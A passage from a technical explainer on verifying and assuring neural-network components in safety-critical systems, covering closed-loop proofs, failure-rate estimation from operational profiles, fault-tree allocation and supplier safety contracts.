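where a describes what the loop does with an existing deviation. If a is 0.9, each step removes a tenth of it. If a is 1.1, each step makes it a tenth larger. Starting from the centre line, the aircraft ends up here:

| a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 m | 0.99 m |
| 1.0 | 1.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 1.1 | 1.6 m | 116 m |

If the runway extends 10 m to each side, the third aircraft leaves it at step 26. All three would pass a component test that allows an error of 0.1 m per decision.

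A network's actions can also bring the system into states that nobody tested. Suppose a steering network learns from videos of careful drivers, and its developers test it on more such videos. A few small errors can put the car close to the verge, where careful drivers rarely go. The test set contains few images from there, so a good score is weak evidence of how the network will steer next. Its errors may grow when the car most needs a correction.

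Finally, the component's specification may leave out the real requirement. Clavière and colleagues explain that aircraft engineers normally break a system requirement down into a complete specification for each part, but can't do this for most neural networks, which are specified only by examples. For the ACAS Xu networks, the examples came from the tables. A network can match the tables on almost every input and still give bad advice at the few moments that determine the outcome of an encounter.

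### Cameras in the loop

The ACAS Xu networks receive a few numbers that can be calculated directly from the positions and speeds of the aircraft. Analyzing a camera-based network requires a model of the camera, such as the generative network mentioned earlier, which produces an image g(s, z) from the state s and values z for conditions such as light. At each step of the loop, the generator produces an image, the perception network uses it to estimate the distance, the controller brakes, and the equations of motion give the next state.

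*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* applies this approach to an emergency brake that acts 20 times a second on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. The study divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tries to prove for each that the car stops short of a stationary obstacle. In a greyscale version, an earlier method left 3,868 cells undecided. The new procedure decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Backward analysis decided more than half of the safe cells.

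In a colour version, after 550 hours, the procedure had proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because it had not reached them yet. These counts don't separate failures that the network caused from those where the car started too close to stop. To separate them, an analyst would have to repeat the run with perfect perception, as in the search for the region of uncertainty.

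A larger perception network with a more modern design had less than half the average error in distance of the simpler one used in the colour version (0.17 m instead of 0.38 m). But in ten hours of computing, the procedure could prove only 10 cells safe with the larger network, compared with 120 for the simpler one. A developer may therefore have to choose between the more accurate network and the one that the tools can verify.

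The proofs cover only pictures the generator can draw, so its design matters. Older generators take random numbers as z, so a proof for a range of z doesn't correspond to any known range of light or weather. The newer generator uses physical quantities, which makes the covered conditions explicit. Its pictures also scored higher for similarity, with 0.82 in colour compared with 0.49 for the older type, where identical pictures score 1. However, the study compared them with pictures from a driving simulator, which themselves only approximate what a real camera would record.

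The model also lets the conditions change at every step, 20 times a second. This makes a proof stronger than it needs to be, but some of the failures might require light that flickers unrealistically.

An analyst with access to the real camera can check the generator by comparing the network's estimates on real and generated pictures of the same distances, much as Schnitzer and colleagues check synthetic test images. A close match is reassuring only for the conditions the real pictures cover.

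### What closed-loop tools can prove in 2026

Closed-loop proofs are harder than proofs about a network alone because errors in the analysis accumulate too. At each step, a forward analysis draws a simple shape, such as a box, around all the states the system could reach. The box also contains some states the system can't reach, and the next step has to start from the whole box. After many steps, the box may overlap the unsafe states even if the system is safe, which leaves the analysis inconclusive.

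*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the current limits of checking a network inside its control loop. Four tools attempted 12 closed-loop benchmarks, whose networks have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Tools that check a network in isolation attempt networks with more than a hundred million parameters. One of the larger closed-loop systems is a drone with 12 state variables that must reach a given height and stay there during a five-second flight. One tool took 33 seconds to prove this, another took almost an hour, and a third could prove it only for a much smaller range of starting states.

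No tool solved a benchmark in which one spacecraft approaches another over 40 seconds, although the network is small and simulations suggest that it is safe. The benchmark is difficult because the speed limit depends on the distance between the two craft. One tool did solve a version with half the range of starting speeds.

Many of these proofs cover ten seconds or less. The longest ACAS Xu collision took 159 seconds to develop, so a five-second proof from the same starting point would have shown no problem. Each proof holds only for the time it covers, so an analyst needs to know how long the real system runs without a reset.

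Other tools extend these limits a little. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine forward and backward analysis. They note that backward analysis has received far less attention, partly because known techniques scale badly. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, analysed 12 problems from the 2025 competition in a version with fixed time steps. Eight of the requirements hold, and their tool proved six of them. It failed on the drone and the spacecraft. The survey *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability among the open challenges, along with the limited range of properties that people can express for neural networks.

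Robust training can make a closed-loop proof easier. The competition includes two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained normally and one trained to withstand uncertainty in its inputs. Both meet the requirement, but one tool took 412 seconds to prove this for the normal network and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. A more robust network can still break its requirement. This happened with the "more robust" of two networks that control a double pendulum. The "less robust" one met its requirement, but the comparison isn't fair because the more robust network had to stay within tighter limits.

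### When the dynamics are unknown

All these methods need the dynamics, meaning the equations for how the machine moves and responds to commands. An analyst who doesn't have them can still test how much the verdict depends on them. One competition benchmark shows why this is necessary. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the benchmark allows the pilot to respond more or less strongly. After a first instruction to climb, for instance, the acceleration may be anywhere from a quarter to a third of gravity. The aircraft starts about 130 ft above the intruder and is already descending towards it:

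| Initial descent | Pilot always responds with the middle value | Pilot always responds with the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Safe | Too close |
| 25.5 ft/s | Too close | Too close |
| 28.5 ft/s | Too close | Too close |

At 22.5 ft/s the verdict depends on how the pilot responds, and more analysis of the networks won't change that. At the other three speeds, both pilot responses give the same verdict. The timing of a network's updates can also change the verdict. One tool modelled a pendulum-balancing network as updating its output continuously instead of 20 times a second. The system then broke its requirement, although the other three tools had proved the original version safe.

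If the analyst knows roughly how the machine behaves, the proof can include the uncertainty. Akinwande and colleagues write one step of the loop as

x(next) = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + e) · δ.

Here x is the state, F(x) describes how it changes without commands, u(x) is the network's command, B is the command's effect, and δ is the step length. The disturbance e can take any value in a set E. A proof then covers every machine whose behaviour differs from the equations only by values in E. For the car whose brakes achieve between 3.4 and 6 m/s², the analyst could use 4.7 m/s² and let e vary by up to 1.3 m/s² either way. This is pessimistic, because e may change at every step while a real car's brakes stay much the same from one moment to the next. A larger E also makes the tool more likely to reach no conclusion.

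An analyst who has recordings of the machine but no equations for it can train a network to predict its movement. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that does this for a simplified drone, to make the problem easier for the tools. The proof then applies to the learned model. To extend it to the real machine, the analyst has to estimate the largest difference between the model and the machine and add it to E. Recordings of normal operation may not reveal that difference, because they contain few of the states that a failing controller would reach.

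Without even a rough bound, the analyst cannot prove safety but can still look for failures. It makes sense to start with a simple model, ideal sensors and random sampling, which found most of the failures in the emergency-brake study. A backward search can then look for the rare cases that sampling misses, as it did for ACAS Xu. Any failure needs to be replayed in a better simulator or on the machine itself, because the simple model may have caused it.

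Clavière and colleagues also suggest using an incomplete proof in a monitor, which would check at the start of each encounter whether it belongs to the proven 90.3% and, if not, hand control to a more robust controller. That controller would have to work in exactly the situations where the networks might not. The list of proven situations also depends on the assumed dynamics, so any mistake in those dynamics would also affect the monitor.

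## Converting robustness measurements into a failure rate

Safety targets usually limit how often a failure may happen, for example once in a given number of flights. The collisions that Bak and Tran found for ACAS Xu show that failures are possible, and an attack success rate shows how many test images are vulnerable, but neither shows how often failures occur in use. To estimate that, an analyst needs the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in actual use.

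### Cells and weights

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine an operational profile with robustness measurements. They want to know λ, the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input. To estimate it, they divide the possible inputs into m small cells and calculate

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells i from 1 to m.

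Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell.

Errors have to be counted against the true label, since otherwise a network that gives every input the same label would have none. But nobody has labelled most of the cells. Dong and colleagues address this with a property called r-separation. In the image datasets researchers have examined, two images with different true labels are always at least 2r apart, and r is usually three to seven times the perturbation limit in robustness studies. If a cell is smaller than r, everything in it should have the same true label, so one labelled example is enough for the whole cell.

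The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose the cell size. Find the smallest distance between examples with different labels, estimate r from it, and make the cells smaller than r.
2. Estimate the weights Opᵢ. Kernel density estimation places a small hump on each recorded input and adds the humps up to a smooth density. The density at a cell's centre times the cell's volume gives Opᵢ. This step needs no labels.
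3. Estimate the error rates λᵢ. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the network mislabels. If a cell contains no labelled example, take the label that the network itself gives most often there. If it contains examples with different labels, set λᵢ to 1 as a precaution.
4. Multiply, add up, and carry the uncertainty of the individual estimates through to λ.

The method depends on several assumptions. The recorded inputs must represent actual use. Many training sets don't, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples for every class. The estimate of r must be correct. Inputs must be spread evenly within each cell, so that all small changes are equally likely. The individual estimates must be independent of each other, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The network must also be right more often than not in every empty cell, or the vote in step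 3 produces the wrong label. Dong and colleagues call this a strong assumption if there are regions where the network performs very badly. Adversarial analysis is meant to find such regions, and finding one shows that the assumption fails there.

### Three estimates for one small network

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, where each point has two coordinates between 0 and 1. The labels could stand for red and green traffic lights. They estimated r at 0.004013 and chose cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They also tried two similar datasets, one with sparse data and one with dense data:

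| Dataset | Test error | Cell error, all cells weighted equally | Cell error, weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimate by almost two thirds. The network makes most of its errors near the border between the two labels, which runs through the middle of the square, and most inputs also fall there. In the sparse dataset the inputs are spread more evenly, so weighting makes little difference.

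The much higher test error is harder to explain. If the test points represent actual use, the test error and λ estimate the same probability and should differ only by chance. The robustness that Dong and colleagues infer from the low cell error would then not explain the gap. The test error is 3.7 times λ in the main example, almost ten times with sparse data, and only 1.5 times with dense data.

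This pattern suggests that the empty cells are responsible. If the network is consistently wrong in an empty cell, its own vote becomes the "true" label and the cell counts as error-free. Fewer data points leave more cells empty. The smoothing in step 2 may also contribute, because it shifts some weight away from the crowded border. An analyst with a representative test set and a test error of 0.0180 should not report 0.0049 as the failure rate without resolving this difference.

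The published upper bound on the failure rate may also be too low. For the main example, it is 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. The method's formula gives this bound only if the published variance of 0.000004 is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

### From a system target to a limit for the network

Even a correct λ is useful only if there is a limit to compare it with, and that limit must come from the surrounding system. Dong and colleagues show how to derive such a limit for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. The vehicle must find every asset on its route, keep a safe distance from it and dock by itself at the end. They tested it in a simulated tank with six kinds of objects.

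A team first goes through the flow of data in the vehicle and asks what would happen if each item were missing, late or wrong. A wrong value from the object detector, for instance, can lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. The team then links each cause to its consequence through a chain of events and joins the chains into a fault tree. At the top of the tree is the event to prevent, such as losing the safe distance to an asset. At the bottom are basic events, such as a misclassification or a broken sensor. Gates connect the levels. If the basic events are independent and have probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

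P(at least one happens) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ≈ p₁ + p₂ for small values
P(both happen) = p₁ · p₂

Engineers can calculate the probability of the top event from those of the basic events, or they can set a tolerable probability for the top event and divide it among the basic events. In the second approach, the share assigned to misclassification limits λ.

The published case does not set such a limit. Dong and colleagues want to base the target on how safely human divers or remote operators do the same work, but they note that data on this may not exist. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues analysed the hazards of the same vehicle in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). They require the classifier's reliability for critical objects to exceed "X", but do not give X a value. In his slides, *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework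 for LES* (2021), Xingyu Zhao, who worked on both studies, leaves the tolerable probability to regulators or future standards.

The numbers in the underwater case all concern the network, so an analyst can't tell from them whether the vehicle is safe enough. Each image has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, the perturbation limit is 0.06, and the network's average precision, a standard score for detectors, ranges from 84% for oil barrels to 99% for gas tanks.

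Invented numbers can show what is missing. Suppose the operator accepts one loss of safe distance in 1,000 missions and allots half of this to misclassification. Suppose also that each mission passes ten assets, and that acoustic guidance, one of the safeguards the team proposed, prevents the loss after nine out of ten misclassifications. Then

10 · λ · 0.1 ≤ 0.0005, so λ ≤ 0.0005.

Without acoustic guidance, the limit is ten times stricter. An analyst who doesn't know whether the vehicle has it must use the stricter limit or report both.

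Multiplying by 0.1 also assumes that the acoustic system works as well after a misclassification as at other times. An object half buried in silt might be hard for both the camera and the acoustic system. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) argues that requiring the causes of perception faults to form a tree severely limits what engineers can model. It proposes networks instead, where one cause can lead to several faults.

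Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a full allocation with real numbers for an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so a malfunction of the warning counts as minor and may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier fault tree allots a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Since a flight passes two such signs on average, the limit for each taxi operation is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000.

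The camera takes 12 pictures in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The warning therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one picture, and the misses are independent, then

P(warning fails) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 pictures. The result reaches the limit at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one picture in ten can thus meet a target of one failure in 5,000, for much the same reason that most attacks on stop signs had no effect on a car with a tracker.

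Pai leaves out false alarms and assumes that the images reach the network undistorted. He suggests that future work could split the permitted error into one part for robustness failures and another for ordinary mistakes, but doesn't give a way to measure the first part.

### Bounds when the profile is unknown

An analyst who knows only part of the system context often has good estimates of λᵢ and none of the weights. Suppose there are three cells, with error rates of 0, 0.001 and 0.2:

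| What the analyst knows about the inputs | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The cells occur with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 | About 0.0003 |
| The cells occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.0204 |
| Nothing | At most 0.2 |
| The third cell occurs at most 1% of the time | At most about 0.003 |
| An attacker chooses the exact input | 1 |

The first two rows describe the same network, but their failure rates differ by a factor of 68. If the weights are unknown, the analyst has to allow for a user whose inputs all fall into the worst cell, so the only bound on the failure rate is 0.2.

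A single fact can improve this a lot. To find the highest possible rate, the analyst gives the worst cell as much weight as the known limits allow, then the second worst, and so on. If the third cell has a weight of at most 0.01, the rate is at most

0.01 · 0.2 + 0.99 · 0.001 ≈ 0.003.

It is therefore worth asking the system's owner how often the worst cells occur before measuring the good cells more precisely. The owner may not need to share much. If none of 300 independent recorded inputs falls into the third cell, the analyst can be 95% confident that the cell's frequency is within the 1% limit, provided future use resembles the records.

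Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a rule for turning usage records into ranges of weights. If m of M recorded inputs fall into a cell, its expected weight lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where the analyst picks a larger s to be more cautious. With 5 of 1,000 inputs and s = 2, the range is 0.50% to 0.70%. It covers different starting beliefs about the weight, but it is not a confidence interval.

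An example from Tunctürk and colleagues shows that the profile is not always the largest source of uncertainty. Three language models read a web page about a chemical and vote on which official hazard statements apply. The researchers first assumed that 20% of the chemicals have a single hazard statement and the rest have several. When they let the 20% vary between 5% and 35%, the range of the system's estimated failure probability widened from 0.026 to 0.038. The profile contributed less uncertainty than the models did because the estimated failure rates for the two groups of chemicals differed by only about 0.04.

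The profile matters more when the cells differ widely. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the expected accuracy is about 87%, but it falls to about 59% if only one tenth resemble the first.

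An attacker who can choose the cell, but not the exact input within it, can raise the failure rate to 0.2. If the attacker can choose the exact input, one failing input is enough to raise the rate to 1, so the second cell, where only one input in 1,000 fails, is as dangerous as the third.

If one input in 1,000 comes from such an attacker, the overall failure rate under the first profile rises from 0.0003 to 0.0013, and the attacker causes more than three quarters of the failures. Improving the network's average reliability would barely help. The share of hostile inputs is also harder to estimate than the frequency of rain or darkness, because people who find that an attack works will probably use it more often.

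### Worst-case and average robustness

A network is robust in the worst case if no permitted change to any input causes an error. If the permitted changes cover everything the system can receive, λ is zero under every profile, including an attacker's, so the analyst doesn't need to know how often each input occurs. Networks rarely achieve this, and verification tools often prove robustness for only some of a classifier's test images. The analyst then needs to know the profile, because the share of inputs that a proof would cover in actual use may be quite different from the share in the test set.

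Average robustness is easier to achieve but means little without a profile, as the three cells show. Dong and colleagues still prefer it. They argue that every practical application tolerates some risk, so showing that errors are rare is enough, and that a worst-case test doesn't measure how rare they are. This is a good argument when errors come from noise or weather, but not when an attacker looks for the rare errors.

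The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same image. For one handwritten digit, Dong and colleagues estimated that a random change of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, causes an error with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A proof tool could not rule out an error in the same range, and an attack found one just outside it, at 0.315. The estimate depends on all changes within the range being equally likely. Dirt on a lens changes neighbouring pixels together, so it could cause errors far more often.

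Training against attacks can improve one measure and worsen another. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it raised test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated λ from 31.5% to 9.7%. Which network is better depends on whether the inputs in use look more like the clean test images or the perturbed ones. For a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut mean average precision from 99% to 80%. Dong and colleagues warn that losing so much accuracy can make a detector less reliable overall.

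*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to combine evidence from development with evidence from operation. Proofs and other checks during development support a limited initial belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴. The method finds the most pessimistic probability distribution that fits this belief, then updates it with the results of operation. The analyst therefore doesn't have to specify a complete set of beliefs about the failure rate. But someone still has to decide how much confidence a proof about small pixel changes justifies, and operation without failures supports a low failure rate only for the same operational profile.

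### Errors in successive frames

The calculation for the "no entry" sign treats the 12 pictures as independent, though Pai acknowledges that they aren't. If the network always misses either all 12 pictures or none, a miss rate of 0.1 makes the warning fail in 10% of cases, 500 times the limit. The failure probability would be highest if misses always came in groups of exactly seven, at 12 × 0.1 / 7, or about 17%. To guarantee that the warning stays within the limit whatever the pattern, the network could miss no more than about one picture in 8,600.

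Pai replies that he uses independence only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them, including the limit for the whole warning function, on realistic sequences of images. This is a fair defence, but it means that most of the evidence must come from the verification. To support a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, engineers need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Someone who knows only that the network misses at most one picture in ten can't conclude that the system meets its target.

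Recent measurements confirm that errors are linked over time. *TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor that uses a detector's internal activity in recent frames to predict when the detector will miss an object. The monitor predicted failures one step ahead as well as it identified current ones, and only somewhat less well up to 1.5 seconds ahead. If failures were independent from frame to frame, recent frames would not help predict a failure in the next one. The monitor is still far from ready for use, because when set to catch 95% of failures, its best version also raised an alarm on about 76% of the frames without a failure. The test covered a single detector and one dataset.

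One remedy is to count encounters instead of frames. Dong and colleagues apply λ only to the frame in which an object first becomes visible, because different objects are closer to independent than successive frames of the same object. They leave tracking the object after that to a separate measure, which they have not developed.

Counting each input only once can change the result considerably. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine chemicals ten times each to every language model, and the best model made no mistakes in its 90 runs. Its estimated failure probability ranged up to 3.6% when they treated the runs as independent, and up to 33.5% when they counted each chemical only once. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported a belief among researchers that dependence has a negligible effect if failures are rare or absent, but called for more studies. The newer figures suggest that the effect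 can be large if the same few inputs make up the whole test.

Redundant networks raise a similar problem. Three networks that vote can fail together if they share training data or receive the same bad picture, so an analyst can't multiply their separate error rates. Tunctürk and colleagues model this by assigning part of the best network's failure probability to a cause that defeats all three. They also point out that the software combining the votes can fail, and that adding networks doesn't make this less likely.

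### Images with too many dimensions

The two-dimensional example needed 62,500 cells. An image from the underwater vehicle contains 196,608 values, so even if each value had only two ranges, there would be 2^196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimate the profile from those. They then draw k of the recorded images at random, measure the error rate λᵢ for small changes around each one, and calculate

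λ ≈ Σ wᵢ · λᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the estimated weight of image i.

This makes the calculation feasible but introduces new weaknesses. The estimate covers only recorded images and those close to them, so it leaves out any kind of scene that nobody recorded. The compression also blurs the background of each image, which Dong and colleagues consider less important. But Gilmer and colleagues made a defended network fail on every image by changing only the background. Two scenes may therefore look the same in the profile despite differences that matter to the classifier.

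The choice of images also affects the estimate of λ. For handwritten digits, the method gave a λ of about 0.05%, although the same network mislabelled 2.35% of its test images. The estimate was probably too low because it used all 70,000 images in the dataset, including the 60,000 used to train the network. An analyst should use only images that the network has not seen. The stated uncertainty reflects only the random choice of images, not errors in the weights or in the measured error rates.

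The analyst can also define larger cells by hand, using conditions such as daylight, rain and distance. Weather records and maps can then supply the weights, even if the owner won't share any images. But the error rate may vary a lot within a large cell, so the test images must represent the whole cell. The assumption that each cell has a single true label also no longer holds.

### Drift

A failure rate applies only as long as the profile does. In the three-cell example, the rate would rise from 0.0003 to 0.0204 if the users' inputs shifted from the first profile to the second, even if the network stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues call such shifts a major challenge for any safety argument based on past operation. Pai suggests estimating how long the inputs will remain stable and limiting the claim to that period.

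Dong and colleagues propose updating the profile while the system is running and adding a detector for sudden changes. The owner can do this with little effort, because counting how often each cell occurs requires no labels. An outside analyst would need to get these counts from the owner, and the counts may lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) addresses this kind of gap by deriving cautious bounds on the failure probability when the records don't show exactly how the software failed in the past.

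If only the cells' weights change, the analyst can keep the measured error rates and recompute the sum with the new weights. This doesn't work if the inputs within a cell change. When a city introduces a new design of stop sign, the cell "stop sign in daylight" may occur as often as before, but its old error rate is weak evidence of the error rate on the new signs, and a monitor that only counts cells would not detect the change.

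## Stating a result so that an unknown system can use it

A failure rate for a detector holds only for one operational profile, but the company that sells the detector may have many customers and know little about any of them. The company can still publish a useful result if it states the conditions under which the result holds, so each customer can check whether its own system meets them. Engineers call this a contract, in which the supplier guarantees certain behaviour of a component as long as listed assumptions about its context hold.

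### Safety elements out of context

Suppliers of car parts have long worked this way. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls a part that a supplier develops with no particular vehicle in mind a "safety element out of context". The standard's guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, include examples for a system, a hardware component and a software component.

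Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe the process in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The supplier first assumes what the vehicle will require of the part and how the part will interact with its surroundings, then develops and tests the part on that basis. A carmaker that installs the part must confirm that the assumptions are true of the actual vehicle. If one is false, engineers must analyse what the mismatch affects. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier's package includes the assumptions, the safety analyses and a safety manual that explains how to integrate, configure and test the part.

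Šljivo and colleagues try this on software that moves the arm of a wheel loader to a stored position. They use strong contracts, which must hold in every vehicle, and weak contracts, which hold only in some. One strong contract assumes that the manufacturer sets a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, and guarantees that the software switches itself off above that limit. One weak contract guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the stored position. It assumes that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, that the hydraulics deviate by at most 0.01, and that the stored position is correct.

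A false assumption is a problem only if the system needs the guarantee that depends on it. For example, a giant loader for closed construction sites doesn't meet the assumption about the hydraulics, but it doesn't need the guarantee because an imprecise stop isn't hazardous there. A smaller loader often works outside construction sites, where precision is critical, so it has a better angle sensor and a check for corrupted memory.

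### Guidance for machine-learned components

A neural network can run exactly as its developers built it and still miss a pedestrian, so a standard about malfunctions does not suit it well. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers such shortcomings by extending ISO 21448, which deals with risks from a system's limitations. It adapts or extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems. It sets no detailed requirements for what makes an AI system safe enough, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Developers instead build an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence, for each project. The document leaves hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle. It has clauses on defining the input space, collecting data from vehicles in use, and repeating validation and approval after retraining. ISO marked it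 for revision in February 2026.

The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy publishes a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out its six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its system and the hazards.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
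3. Justify the choice of data.
4. Justify the training.
5. Verify the trained model on inputs it did not see in training.
6. Check that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is part of that system.

Paterson and colleagues stress that nobody can make a safety claim about a machine-learned component without referring to the system it is part of. In their example, a detector reads a road sign correctly but misjudges its location, so a car on a motorway stops abruptly for a sign that applies only to the exit.

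A supplier therefore cannot use either document to declare a network safe apart from the system it will be used in. A supplier without a customer would have to assume the answers to AMLAS's first stage, much as the supplier of any other safety element out of context does. It would have to leave the last stage to the integrator, the company that builds the network into a system.

### The assume-guarantee rule

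Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this division of work precise. Let N be the network, R the rest of the system and its surroundings, and Φ the requirement on the whole. The contract consists of assumptions A and a guarantee G. If

1. N meets G whenever A holds,
2. R ensures A, and
3. G together with R implies Φ,

then the system meets Φ. The supplier can work on the first statement without knowing the car's brakes, and the integrator can check the other two without seeing the network's parameters.

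In a closed loop, the reasoning can become circular. A detector's guarantee may assume that the car drives no faster than 15 m/s, while the car's speed depends on the detector's output. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, note that rules exist for such cases but need an inductive argument. For instance, engineers can show that the assumption A and the guarantee G both hold at the start, and that if both have held so far, both hold at the next step.

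Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the basic rule to a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. A network classifies the light and a braking system reacts to the label. The contract for the braking system and vehicle is "if the label is red, the car stops within three seconds". To meet the requirement, the network then has to label every red light as red, but confusing green with yellow may be tolerable.

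The network's half is the hard part, because no formula defines a picture of a red light. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose grouping similar training images that have the same label. For each group, with centre c and radius r, a verification tool tries to prove that

f(x) = f(c) for every x with ‖x − c‖ < r.

The network's contract consists of all the regions where the proof succeeds. The traffic light is only an illustration, but the technique had already proved 177 regions safe in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advisory, and in the other 52 the proof rules out only particular wrong ones. A camera image has far more dimensions than the five inputs of ACAS Xu, so regions around training images would probably miss most pictures a car encounters.

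Engineers can also use the weakest-assumption algorithm mentioned earlier to derive the network's half from the rest of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* applies the algorithm to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. Each quantity is divided into three ranges, so the network can give nine different estimates.

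If the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, the controller has to turn left. Three of the nine estimates make it turn left, and two of them are wrong. If the aircraft is far to the right but pointing straight ahead, six estimates are safe, because only a right turn would take it off the taxiway. An attack that changes one safe estimate into another counts as a success in a component test, but it can't cause a failure at that step.

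### A contract for the pedestrian detector

With a camera, the first statement of the rule is usually beyond proof. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes it as a condition on every input i:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, N(i)).

He argues that engineers can only infer it from evidence, so they accept a sufficiently low failure rate among inputs that satisfy A. He also argues that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague, because a usable guarantee has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the network must detect one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate.

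The supplier of the pedestrian detector from the earlier example might write the following contract, in which all the numbers are invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | Version 3.1, with a checksum of its parameters |
| Input conditions | Camera 1.2–1.6 m above the road, at least 20 images per second; speed at most 15 m/s; light at the pedestrian at least 10 lux; visibility at least 200 m; pedestrian at least 1 m tall and at least half visible from 60 m onwards |
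| Perturbation set | Image brightness up to 20% higher or lower; dirt on up to 5% of the lens |
| Attacker access | None: nobody alters the camera data, or wears or places anything designed to fool the detector |
| Guarantee | In at least 99.9% of approaches, the detector reports the pedestrian by 45 m, then never misses more than two images in a row |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent approaches with varied brightness and dirt, no failures (95% confidence); a search for the worst brightness and dirt in 300 of them, no failures |
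| Expiry | Any retraining, or any change to the parameters, image processing or number format |

The supplier doesn't know what brakes its customers use, so it chose a distance that suits the weakest brakes it considers plausible. At 15 m/s, with a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², a delay of half a second and a margin of 2 m, a car needs 7.5 + 33.1 + 2 = 42.6 m.

The 3,000 approaches support the 99.9% figure for brightness and dirt like those in the tests. The search for worse combinations may have missed some, so the contract gives no guarantee for the worst case. The contract expires when the network is retrained because a new version can fail where the old one succeeded, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

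The operator of the security gate can't rely on this contract, because it excludes clothing designed to fool the detector. The photo sorter doesn't need a guarantee about distance.

### When one assumption fails

Suppose a carmaker wants to use the detector in a car that brakes at 6 m/s² and starts braking half a second after the first detection. Its engineers compare the contract with the car:

1. They check each assumption. The camera is 1.4 m above the road and takes 30 images per second, software limits the speed to 15 m/s, and the car doesn't operate in fog, heavy rain or snow. But it also drives on unlit roads at night, where the light is below 10 lux.
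2. They look for guarantees that depend on the false assumption. Here there is only one guarantee, and on unlit roads it doesn't apply. The detector may work well there, but the contract gives no evidence of that.
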